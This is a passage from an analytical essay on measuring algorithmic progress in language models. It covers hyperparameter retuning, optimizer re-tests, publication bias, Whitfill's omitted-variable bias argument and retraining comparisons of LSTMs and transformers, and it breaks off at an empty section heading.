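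Secrecy can make progress look slower than it is. In the last invented example, the best methods again double in efficiency every year, but from 2021 onwards companies keep them secret for longer and longer.

| Year | Best methods anywhere | Best published methods | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2020 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 2022 | 16 | 8 | 1 year |
| 2024 | 64 | 16 | 2 years |
| Yearly factor | 2.0 | 1.6 | |

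If the delay then stayed at two years, published methods would again improve at the true rate. Whitfill shows formally that secrecy can also bias the estimated benefit of compute, and that the direction of this bias depends on whether the developers with the most compute also have the best methods.

### Retuning the LSTM

The clearest evidence of unequal tuning comes from two of the sources that Ho and colleagues use. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained the LSTM, which dates from 1997, and two newer designs that had beaten it in published results. The newer designs were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of designs.

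Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of parameters, either 10 or 24 million, and used the same software to tune all three. The software adjusted six or seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising the text. It used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings.

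The table gives test perplexities for models with about 24 million parameters. The published LSTM result on Penn Treebank is from a 28-million-parameter model.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, published | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 87.7 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | – | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | – | 69.8 |

In the published results, the LSTM was the worst of the three models on Penn Treebank, but after retuning it was the best on both texts. Even with 10 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 59.6 on Penn Treebank, better than the published 62.4 of a NAS model with 54 million.

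Retraining the same model with different random starting values changed perplexity by about 0.4 to 0.5, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 reliable. Most of the gaps between models are larger than that. But the LSTM's lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is partly due to the team trying LSTMs with one, two and four layers and NAS with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS scored 59.7, a difference too small to be reliable.

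On a third dataset, where models predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, the best published RHN still slightly outperformed the retuned LSTM, at 1.27 bits per character against 1.30. Melis and colleagues think this is because they trained their models for only about a tenth as long.

They also suggest that the LSTM gained most from retuning because the RHN's inventors had probably already tuned the RHN more than the LSTM. They consider such uneven tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a new design. By the 1/20 rule, retuning on Penn Treebank was equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute for the LSTM, 1.3 times for the RHN and 1.4 times for NAS. Not all of the LSTM's gain comes from hyperparameters, since the retuned version also had extra connections between its layers.

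The dataset used for tuning also mattered. Earlier researchers had typically reused their Penn Treebank settings on WikiText-2. When Melis and colleagues did the same, their LSTM scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2 itself. That improvement is equivalent to about a doubling of compute.

In a historical dataset, early scores therefore partly reflect how well people tuned their models. If poor tuning made early models 2.3 times less efficient than they could have been, and recent models have no such handicap, correcting for this would lower a measured rate of 3.0 times a year over nine years to about 2.7. With the shallower scaling implied by the preprint's exponents, the rate would fall to about 2.5.

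It is debatable whether estimates of algorithmic progress should exclude gains from hyperparameter tuning. Knowing good settings is part of knowing how to train a model, and later teams can reuse them without repeating the search. But the search takes compute that the dataset doesn't record. Melis and colleagues' software needed about 1,500 trials to tune one LSTM, which could have taken on the order of 1,500 times the compute of the final run. Ho and colleagues exclude models from automated architecture searches, but not models with heavily tuned hyperparameters. If teams use more compute for tuning over the years, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is due to unrecorded compute.

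### Re-tests of claimed training speed-ups

Similar problems affect recent claims about optimizers, the rules that determine how training updates a model's parameters. Several papers claim that their new optimizer reaches the same loss as AdamW, the long-time standard, with half the training.

Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on 1 to 8 times the amount of data that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law recommends. For the smaller models, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They then calculated each optimizer's speed-up from the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW would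 need 1.4 times as much data.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for optimizers of this type |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for optimizers of this type |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 0.3 to 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Muon | 1.3 to 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

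The main cause was a weak baseline. Many of the papers trained AdamW with a learning rate taken from GPT-3's recipe, which is too low for small models. Correcting the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains. The Soap paper had tuned AdamW separately, and its claim was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

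The figure of 1.1 for the largest models is less certain than the others. At this size, Wen and colleagues ran 20 configurations of AdamW on the smallest amount of data, but only two of Muon and one of Soap, using settings extrapolated from smaller models, so this time the baseline was tuned more than the other two. With the most data, Muon's loss was 2.748 and AdamW's was 2.752. This gap of 0.004 is barely larger than the error of up to 0.003 that the team found when it checked its extrapolated settings for AdamW.

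Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They also found that AdamW caught up with some of its rivals in longer runs, but they ranked MARS above Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly better. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to the amount of text processed per update and to differences in tuning. Careful re-tests can therefore disagree about which method is best, though both of these suggest that the advantages over AdamW are smaller than many papers claim.

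Studies from 2026 show that some of the gains are real:

- *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again measured a speed-up of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20% to 30% for a new variant called MuonH. The variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both of those runs by hand.
- *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested another change to Muon and found that most of its apparent benefit disappeared when both versions were tuned. A small advantage remained in all four repeated runs, and the share of the benefit that survived tuning grew with model size.
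- *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. With equal training time, AdamW was ahead on language, because the standard version of Muon spent over half of the training time on the optimizer's own calculations.

If a dataset records compute using the formula 6ND, it leaves out the optimizer's calculations, so Muon's saving in compute would appear as large as its saving in data. The error should be small in well-engineered training runs, where the overhead can be under 10% according to Wen and colleagues.

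*When Does Muon Actually Win?* also measured how much the results depend on the choice of configuration. Picking a tested configuration at random, instead of the best one, worsened a measure of validation performance by 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. A paper that reports only the best configuration of each therefore overstates Muon's typical performance more than AdamW's.

Changes to the transformer's architecture have had similar problems. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 of them with the same code and training recipe, and concluded that most did not help. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reached the same conclusion for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. It judged the changes on practical tasks instead of perplexity, and repeated runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

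These re-tests are a good reason not to estimate progress by multiplying the gains that papers claim. Five claimed gains of 2 times each multiply to 32 times, but if each is really 1.2 times, the total is about 2.5 times. Multiplying can overstate progress even when each gain is measured accurately, because gains can overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a set of improvements gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, although multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7 times.

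Ho and colleagues' estimate doesn't have this weakness, because they use the scores of complete models rather than the claimed advantage over a baseline. The re-tests are evidence that researchers tune their own methods more than the methods they compare them with, not that the estimated overall rate of 3 times a year is too high.

### How strong the bias is elsewhere

Researchers have measured publication bias more directly in another area of machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow and compare their speed with standard numerical methods. Of 82 papers, 76 claimed that the neural network beat the standard method and 4 reported that it lost. Sixty of the 76 used a weak baseline, such as a slow method or one set to be far more accurate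 than the neural network. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, and the standard method won seven.

They also found a way to detect unreported results. They examined 60 papers on a type of neural network known in the field to be slower than standard methods. Only 5 of these papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed their method was faster. Researchers had little to gain from reporting that their method was slower, and most of the 60 papers omitted the comparison altogether.

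Registered reports in psychology provide an estimate of how many negative results are normally missing from the published literature. Journals that accept these reports review a study's plan and agree to publish the study whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

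These percentages don't apply directly to language models. They show that selection can be strong, but not how it changes over time or with model size.

### Why funnel plots fit poorly

Researchers usually check for publication bias with a funnel plot. They collect many studies of the same effect, such as the benefit of a drug, and plot each study's result against its precision. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely and evenly around the average, while those of large studies should cluster close to it. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the plot is empty.

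Language models don't fit this design. They have no common effect to estimate, since each model differs in size, data, date and method. Larger models also perform better, so a plot of score against size would be lopsided even without publication bias. Most papers report one score per model with no standard error. Random variation between training runs could provide one, but it is small compared with the differences between methods. In Melis and colleagues' experiments it was about 0.5 points of perplexity, while retuning lowered the LSTM's perplexity by more than 10 points. Tests for suspicious patterns in p-values don't work either, because papers on language models rarely report p-values.

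The method in Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, is a closer fit. They studied programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. In the published results, accuracy fell as the number of patients grew, although more data should make such programs better. Saidi and colleagues explain this with a model in which accuracy rises with sample size on average but varies more in small samples, and teams publish only results above some threshold. Most of the lucky high scores then come from small samples. Overfitting, where a program picks up accidental features of its test data, adds to the effect.

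They estimate the true curve by truncated regression, which takes into account that results below the threshold are missing. It recovered the right curve in simulations. On real data, they compared its estimates of the highest achievable accuracy with later, larger studies:

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84 to 96) | 91% |
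| Schizophrenia | 73% (70 to 81) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80 to 93) | 75% |

The later result fell inside the interval for two of the three conditions.

Researchers could add a similar threshold to the equation for language-model loss, with a stricter one for small models. The main difficulty is that they would have to assume how efficiency varies among all models, including unpublished ones. Saidi and colleagues assume a bell curve, which is reasonable for chance errors in test accuracy. But differences in methods and tuning may be distributed quite differently, and a wrong assumption could lead researchers to correct for a bias that doesn't exist.

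### Comparisons within the published record

Many papers contain both a headline model, which the authors want to look good, and a baseline that they trained themselves. Researchers could look for changes in selection by converting the difference between the two into compute and plotting it against each paper's date. A roughly constant gap would suggest that selection hasn't changed much. A growing gap could mean that selection has tightened, baselines have become weaker, or new methods have become better. Retraining some of the baselines with proper tuning would help separate these explanations.

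This would require going back to the papers, because Ho and colleagues' collection rules leave out many baselines. It should also exclude scores that authors copied from earlier work, which add no new information.

Model families allow a more direct test of whether small models need to be unusually good to get published. When a developer releases a family in many sizes, such as OPT, the small models are published whether or not they are impressive. If small models published on their own are consistently more efficient than small family members from the same year, selective publication is probably occurring. If the difference shrinks as models get larger, this selection also biases the estimated benefit of compute. The comparison would have to account for training data, since small standalone models were often trained on the benchmark's own training set.

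A researcher could also look for results that are missing from individual papers. NAS did well on Penn Treebank, which its inventors had used to select it, but did clearly worse than the LSTM when Melis and colleagues tested both on WikiText-2. If models whose papers report results on only one of the standard texts tend to do worse when someone else tests them on another, authors are probably choosing the texts that suit their models.

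### Registries of training runs

Measuring publication bias directly requires data on unpublished runs. In a registry, teams would record each model's design, size, data and planned tests before training it, then add the result even if the run failed. Researchers could then calculate what share of runs were published in each year and size range, and how much better the published runs were than the unpublished ones.

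Wen and colleagues published the logs of their runs. Their 20 AdamW runs with 1.2 billion parameters include one with too high a learning rate, which ended with a loss of 7.347, while the best reached 2.904. The median was 2.91, and the gap between it and the best is equivalent to only about 5% more training data. Reporting the best run therefore makes little difference when a team is already close to good settings, but much more when a new method has been tuned thoroughly and the baseline hasn't. The logs cover one project and were released afterwards, so they can't show which other projects never led to a paper.

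*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends registered reports for machine learning, as do McGreivy and Hakim. One argument for them is that reviewers could point out a weak baseline before a team uses its compute. Academic groups might accept them, but companies that keep their methods secret would have little reason to join, so a registry would do more to reveal failed runs than successes that companies withhold.

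## When the quality of a lab's methods affects how much compute it uses

A lab usually knows how good its methods are before it starts a large training run, because it has already tested them in smaller runs. It can take this into account when deciding how much data and compute to use. In August 2025, Whitfill argued that such decisions can bias any estimate of algorithmic progress based on published models.

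The dataset includes each model's size and amount of training data, but not how good its lab's methods were compared with other labs' that year. Suppose that labs with better methods also train on more data. Their models have lower losses for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data. It therefore overestimates the benefit of more data and attributes too little of the improvement over the years to better methods. If labs with better methods train on less data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to better methods.

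### The data-only model

Whitfill simplifies Ho and colleagues' equation by assuming unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss, which leaves only the data term. Adding the hidden quality ε of a lab's methods gives

L = B/(e^ε·D)^b · e^(−q·t)

A lab with ε = 0.7 gets as much out of each token as an average lab at the same date gets out of two. In logarithms, the equation becomes

ln L = ln B − b·ln D − q·t − b·ε

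The aim is to estimate r = q/b, the yearly growth rate of effective data. A researcher who doesn't know ε can only fit ln L to ln D and t. Although ε is unrelated to the date, it may well be correlated with ln D. If so, leaving it out causes an error that economists call omitted-variable bias.

Leaving out parameters may not matter much, because data efficiency accounts for 0.90 of the total yearly growth rate of 0.96 in the preprint by Ho and colleagues, although the split between data and parameters is unreliable. Whitfill notes that the same argument applies to parameters.

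### The direction and size of the bias

Whitfill proves a theorem about the direction of the bias. It assumes that datasets grow over time, that more data lowers the loss and that methods improve. If labs with better methods use more data than others at the same date, the fit understates progress. If they use less, it overstates progress. In symbols,

sign(estimated r − true r) = −sign(c)

where c is the covariance between ln D and ε. The theorem also requires c > −v, where v is the variance of ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. Without this condition, the fitted exponent could be zero or negative, as if more data didn't help at all.

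The proof also gives the size of the bias in a large sample:

estimated r − true r = −(r + s)·c/(v + c)

Here s is the yearly growth of ln D. Collecting more models of the same kind doesn't reduce this bias.

The table shows an example with a true rate of 0.45, data growth of 0.5 and a true exponent of 0.37.

| Covariance c | Fitted exponent | Fitted time term | Estimated rate | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
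| −0.2v | 0.296 | 0.204 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.167 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| +0.2v | 0.444 | 0.130 | 0.29 | 1.3 |

The loss falls equally fast in all three rows, and the regression estimates this total correctly. The error comes from using the wrong exponent to convert the fall in loss into effective data. Effective data truly grows by 0.95 a year, of which 0.5 comes from larger datasets and 0.45 from better methods. In the first row, the exponent is 20% too low, so effective data appears to grow by 1.19 a year. Subtracting the 0.5 for larger datasets leaves 0.69 for better methods, which is 53% above the true rate.

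### Simulations with the real dataset

Whitfill tested the theorem on simulated losses, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the exponent to 0.37 and the true rate to 0.45, about half of Ho and colleagues' estimate. He drew ε from a bell curve whose standard deviation was half the average model's accumulated progress since the reference year. He then varied the correlation between ε and ln D from −1 to 1, running 1,000 simulations for each value.

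The true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the regression estimated 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These are logarithmic growth rates, so effective data doubles every 18 months at the true rate, every 50 months at the low estimate and every 9 months at the high one.

Both results fit the formula if ln D grows by about 0.95 a year in the dataset and c is about a quarter of v in size. The errors are also unequal, since the high estimate is 48 points above the true value and the low one is 28.5 points below it. Not knowing the direction of the bias is therefore no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

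Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes too seriously, because they depend on the assumed distribution of ε, especially its variance. By the formula, halving the standard deviation of ε would narrow the range from 16.5–93% to about 29–65%.

### Which direction is more likely

Whitfill suggests that the correlation could be positive because companies with the largest datasets tend to have the best methods, since good data engineering goes along with good algorithms. Or it could be negative because better methods reduce the need for data. In his hypothetical example, Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and cares only about having the leading model, so it can stay ahead with a modest amount of data and has no reason to use more.

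A positive correlation could also arise without any decision by the lab. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that the gain from better methods depends strongly on the amount of compute. If the same new method helps large runs more than small ones, labs with large runs will seem to have better methods.

There is little direct evidence on whether labs with better methods use more or less compute. In their study of 809 models, Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to use compute less efficiently, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Errors in the compute figures could also produce this pattern, because overstating a developer's compute makes its models look both larger and less efficient.

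In Ho and colleagues' dataset, the switch to web text probably creates some negative correlation. Web-trained models have far more data, but each token is less useful for predicting Wikipedia articles. This makes recent models look worse, and it also makes data look less useful, which exaggerates progress. When Ho and colleagues left out models that hadn't trained on the benchmark's training set or had trained on its test set, the published data exponent rose, as expected, from 0.030 to 0.037, but the change is well within the uncertainty.

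### The ninefold figure

Whitfill makes a first estimate of the bias by comparing two estimates of b. Controlled experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, and the later replication *Chinchilla Scaling*, give about 0.37. These experiments hold the methods fixed, so differences between labs can't affect the result. Ho and colleagues' preprint gives about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is q/b, a value of b nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. With the published version's value of 0.030, the factor is 12.

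A ninefold error would change the picture completely. The preprint's doubling time of 8.4 months would become about 76 months, and the yearly factor would fall from 2.7 to 1.1. Forecasts that use the rate would change too. In a joint post, Ho and Whitfill estimate the returns to AI research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. If the returns exceed 1, AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate. With efficiency growing about 3-fold a year, their central inputs give about 0.96. Dividing the growth rate by nine would lower this to about 0.1. (They also discuss compute bottlenecks, which would lower the returns further.)

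In Epoch AI's explainer, Anson Ho concedes that it is "clearly false" that all labs have equally good software at a given date, and calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks there is a decent case for severalfold progress a year, partly because different approaches give similarly fast rates. But Whitfill's argument applies to almost all estimates based on observed models, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias.

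Whitfill calls the ninefold figure very much a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many reasons. His formula also gives reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. The ninefold figure corrects only the exponent, but selection also changes the fitted time term. Suppose the natural log of dataset size grew by 0.5 a year. With the preprint's values, the data-only model implies that the log of the loss fell by 0.04 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.056 a year, which is a fall in loss of about 5%. If the true exponent were 0.37, larger datasets alone would have lowered the log of the loss by 0.185 a year, which is a fall in loss of about 17%. For the loss to have fallen by only 5% a year, methods would have to have become worse, so that each token lost about 30% of its value every year.

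Selection could explain the whole gap without this absurd result only if training datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. They may have grown slowly among models tested on the same text, since many of those models trained on the same fixed corpus. But Whitfill's simulation results imply that, across all the models in the data, training datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year. So selection probably explains only part of the difference between 0.04 and 0.37.

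Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponents to the range of compute in their data. Most of the models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The steep curve from Hoffmann and colleagues and the shallow one from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* diverge strongly only below about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and above 10²², so a fit to these data would have trouble distinguishing a steep scaling law from a shallow one.

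### Irreducible loss

Another possible reply is that leaving irreducible loss out of the main fit can, by itself, make the exponent look too small without making progress look too fast. This is our own reasoning and appears in neither Whitfill's note nor Ho and colleagues' papers.

Suppose that the true equation is

L = E + (B/D^b)·e^(−q·t)

and that the reducible part, L − E, makes up 13% of the loss. Raising ln D by a small amount lowers the reducible part by b times that amount, but lowers the total loss by only 13% as much in proportion. A fit that assumes E = 0 would therefore find an exponent of 0.13 × 0.37, or about 0.05. The time term shrinks in the same way. If the true rate is 0.9 a year, q is 0.333 and appears as 0.043. The ratio of the two fitted values is still 0.9.

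The ratio stays the same because data and date affect the loss only through effective data. At a rate of 0.9, a model released a year later needs 59% less data to reach the same loss, whatever the shape of the curve. The ninefold figure would then be an artefact of dividing a shrunken time term by an exponent that hasn't shrunk.

This is approximate, since the reducible share gets smaller as models improve. A share of 13% is also too low for the dataset as a whole. At a loss of 3, a 13% share would require an irreducible loss of 2.6, but the preprint's direct comparison with Gopher covers losses from 1.87 to 2.32, all of which are lower. If the irreducible loss were as high as 1.87, the reducible share at a loss of 3 would be 38%, and an exponent of 0.37 would appear as 0.14. Irreducible loss could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

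Ho and colleagues considered whether leaving out irreducible loss explains their low exponents, and put little weight on the idea. When they added the term, the fit set it close to zero:

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, WikiText-103 | 0.000 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.250) | 0.000 (90% interval −0.007 to 0.070) |
| Data exponent without the term | 0.040 | 0.030 |
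| Data exponent with the term | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Doubling time with the term | 8.8 months (95% interval 4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 months (90% interval 2.4 to 10.8) |

The check shows that the doubling time barely changes when the fit adds a term for irreducible loss and sets it near zero, but such values are unrealistic. An irreducible loss of zero would mean that a good enough model could predict every word of Wikipedia with certainty, and the central estimates for WikiText-2 are negative, which is impossible. The results are therefore weaker evidence against the reply than they appear, because they don't show how a realistic value would affect the doubling time.

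Their explanation based on the range of compute also depends on irreducible loss. Exponents of 0.3 for parameters and data give a compute exponent of 0.15. Without irreducible loss, increasing compute from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP would reduce the loss by a factor of 4.6 with that exponent, but by a factor of only 1.7 with an exponent of 0.05. The steeper curve can resemble the shallower one over this range only because it levels off towards an irreducible loss.

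A better test would be to fix the irreducible loss at several plausible values, such as 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and refit the other parameters. If the exponents rose while the doubling time stayed about the same, the low exponents would be much less worrying. A considerably longer doubling time would support Whitfill's conclusion, though not necessarily his explanation.

### Experiments and instruments

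Whitfill suggests two ways around the problem. One is to assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments, so that neither can depend on the quality of a lab's methods. The other is to find an instrumental variable, something that changes how much compute a lab uses but has no other connection to the quality of its methods.

A researcher with an instrument first estimates the part of the variation in compute that it explains, then uses only that part to estimate the effect of compute on loss. Whitfill doesn't propose a particular instrument, and good ones are hard to find. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might work, since it reduces a lab's compute for reasons unrelated to its algorithms. But a long shortage could lead the lab to develop more efficient methods, which would make the instrument invalid. Funding is a poor choice because investors prefer labs with good methods.

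The old test corpora offer a rough substitute. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, but WikiText-103 has 49 times as much training text. Both corpora have fixed sizes, so the amount of training text doesn't depend on the quality of a lab's methods. Grave and colleagues' LSTM without a cache had a perplexity of 99.3 on WikiText-2 and 48.7 on WikiText-103. In the data-only model, this improvement corresponds to an exponent of 0.043, close to the preprint's 0.040. In the full equation, where the data term is perhaps half of the loss, it would correspond to about 0.1.

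Both values are far below 0.37, and differences between labs can't be the reason because both models come from one team. An exponent of 0.1 would still allow a sizeable overstatement. This is only one pair of models, and the larger vocabulary of WikiText-103 hides some of the benefit of more data. A researcher could collect many such pairs from published papers and correct for vocabulary.

### Developer effects in the regression

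Another approach is to give each developer its own constant in the equation, as Mertens and colleagues do. The constant accounts for lasting differences between developers, so if one always has better methods and uses more compute, the advantage from its methods no longer biases the estimated benefit of compute.

A constant for each developer doesn't account for changes in that developer's methods over time. If a developer improves its methods faster than the rest of the field while also increasing its compute, the regression still overestimates the effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let the developer effects vary over time, and they note that such changes become part of the unexplained variation. That variation is large, since it includes the 41-fold spread in efficiency among major developers' models. A developer may also choose the size of each model based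 on how well its latest methods work.

Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten major developers that have their own constants. The other 687 share three constants, for small, medium and large developers. So for most of the sample, the regression can't distinguish a good lab from a mediocre one of similar size.

Developer effects would be even harder to use in Ho and colleagues' dataset, where many research groups probably contribute only a few models. It may be better to estimate the benefit of scale within model families, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. This removes most of the bias from differences between labs, as long as the developer used an equally good training recipe for every size in the family. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of family.

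## Checking the estimate by retraining old and new methods

The experiments that Whitfill recommends are practical at small scale. A researcher trains an old method and a new one at several sizes and compares how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Both methods use the same tokenizer and test text, and the researcher knows exactly how much compute each run used and gives bad results as much weight as good ones. The researcher also decides how much compute each method gets, so the quality of a lab's methods can't affect the result.

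Retraining also has weaknesses. The researcher chooses which methods to test and may miss important ones. Old methods can look worse than they were if they aren't tuned properly, as Melis and colleagues showed with the LSTM. Most of these experiments are also very small. The final runs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the main study of this kind, took three days on eight GPUs.

### Adding up the small improvements

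The team first measured the effects of individual changes to the transformer. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Old component | New component | Compute saved by the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values after each layer | Rescaling them before each layer | 1.87 times |
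| SGD, a simple optimizer | AdamW | 1.67 times |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word positions | Rotary encoding | 1.44 times |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 times |

These gains overlap. Reversing four of the changes at once should have cost a factor of 3.55 according to the separate measurements, but it cost only 1.33. (That figure comes from lines fitted to many runs. Individual training curves gave 2.7, so it is uncertain by a factor of about 2.)

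Moving from an LSTM to the modern transformer cut the compute needed to reach this loss by a factor of 7.9. The team also reviewed other studies for changes it hadn't tested, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It estimated that those changes together gave a gain of less than 10 times, for a total of under 100 times between 2012 and 2023. That would be at most 1.5 times a year, about half the central estimate of Ho and colleagues.

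### LSTMs and transformers at larger sizes

To find out whether the gains grow with scale, the team trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. All of them learned from the web corpus C4. The best results at each level of compute C fit these curves:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. Setting the two losses equal shows that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The next table is calculated from the two curves, and its last column spreads each gain evenly over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

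| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 times as much | 1.2 |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 times | 1.4 |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 times | 1.6 |
| 10²¹ | 1,300 times | 1.9 |
| 10²² | 3,200 times | 2.1 |
| 10²³ | 7,900 times | 2.3 |

Most other changes save a similar factor at every scale in the experiments. This holds for the changes since 2017, because a transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

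The other exception is the split between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws led developers to use too many parameters and too little data, a mistake that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected in 2022. By the study's formula, the mistake barely increased the compute needed at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but multiplied it by about 3 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³.

### Extrapolating to 2023

The team extended the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, which it estimated from a trend at roughly 10²² FLOP. The latest version of the paper gives a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. An earlier version gave 6,930 times, or 2.2 times a year, and Epoch AI's explainer still uses that figure. In both versions, most of the gain comes from the switch to transformers and the better split between parameters and data.

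The paper compares its 11-year total with the 22,000-fold gain from Ho and colleagues, which covers only the nine years from 2014 to 2023. That comparison gives a gap of about 6.5-fold. Extending the Ho estimate to 11 years, at a doubling time of 7.5 months, raises it to about 200,000-fold and the gap to about 60-fold. Comparing the yearly factors, 2.1 and 3.0, avoids the mismatch in periods.

In Epoch AI's explainer, Anson Ho objects that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. For the LSTM, it covers more than eight. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but an LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. Nobody knows whether the LSTM's curve stays straight over that range.

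Small errors in the exponents therefore change the estimate a lot. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. Without fixing the loss at that point, the total gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The assumed irreducible loss of 1.9 mattered much less.

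Tuning could also change the result. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that Melis and colleagues recommended, and 5.9 without dropout. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute, which matches the transformer's whole measured advantage at small scale. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version. But it acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, or even change the exponent, and that it found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs.

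The observational data also fit the extrapolation poorly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage is equivalent to 9.6 times the compute, with an interval whose upper end is 34.5. For most of the models in their dataset, the retraining curves imply an advantage of about 60 to 3,200 times. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, because their equation includes some of the improvement in a term for the passage of time, and their non-transformers include better designs than a plain LSTM. Still, I trust the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale more than the figure of 3,360.

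### Why the rate depends on the reference method

If a method's advantage grows with compute, developers can get more out of it each year without inventing anything. Suppose every leading developer uses the same mixture-of-experts transformer and increases its compute by a factor of 4.2 a year, the growth rate the study assumes. Algorithmic efficiency measured against LSTMs then grows by 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as models get larger. It doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because the mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a constant factor of about 2.

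Both figures describe the same models. (The 63% is approximate. The fitted exponents give 49% or 75% a year, depending on whether the LSTM's or the transformer's compute grows by 4.2 times.) The first figure estimates how much compute 2012 methods would need to match current models. It is little help in predicting how much more efficient next year's methods will be than today's, so a forecaster who extends it has to assume that compute will keep growing.

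### What this means for a mixed dataset

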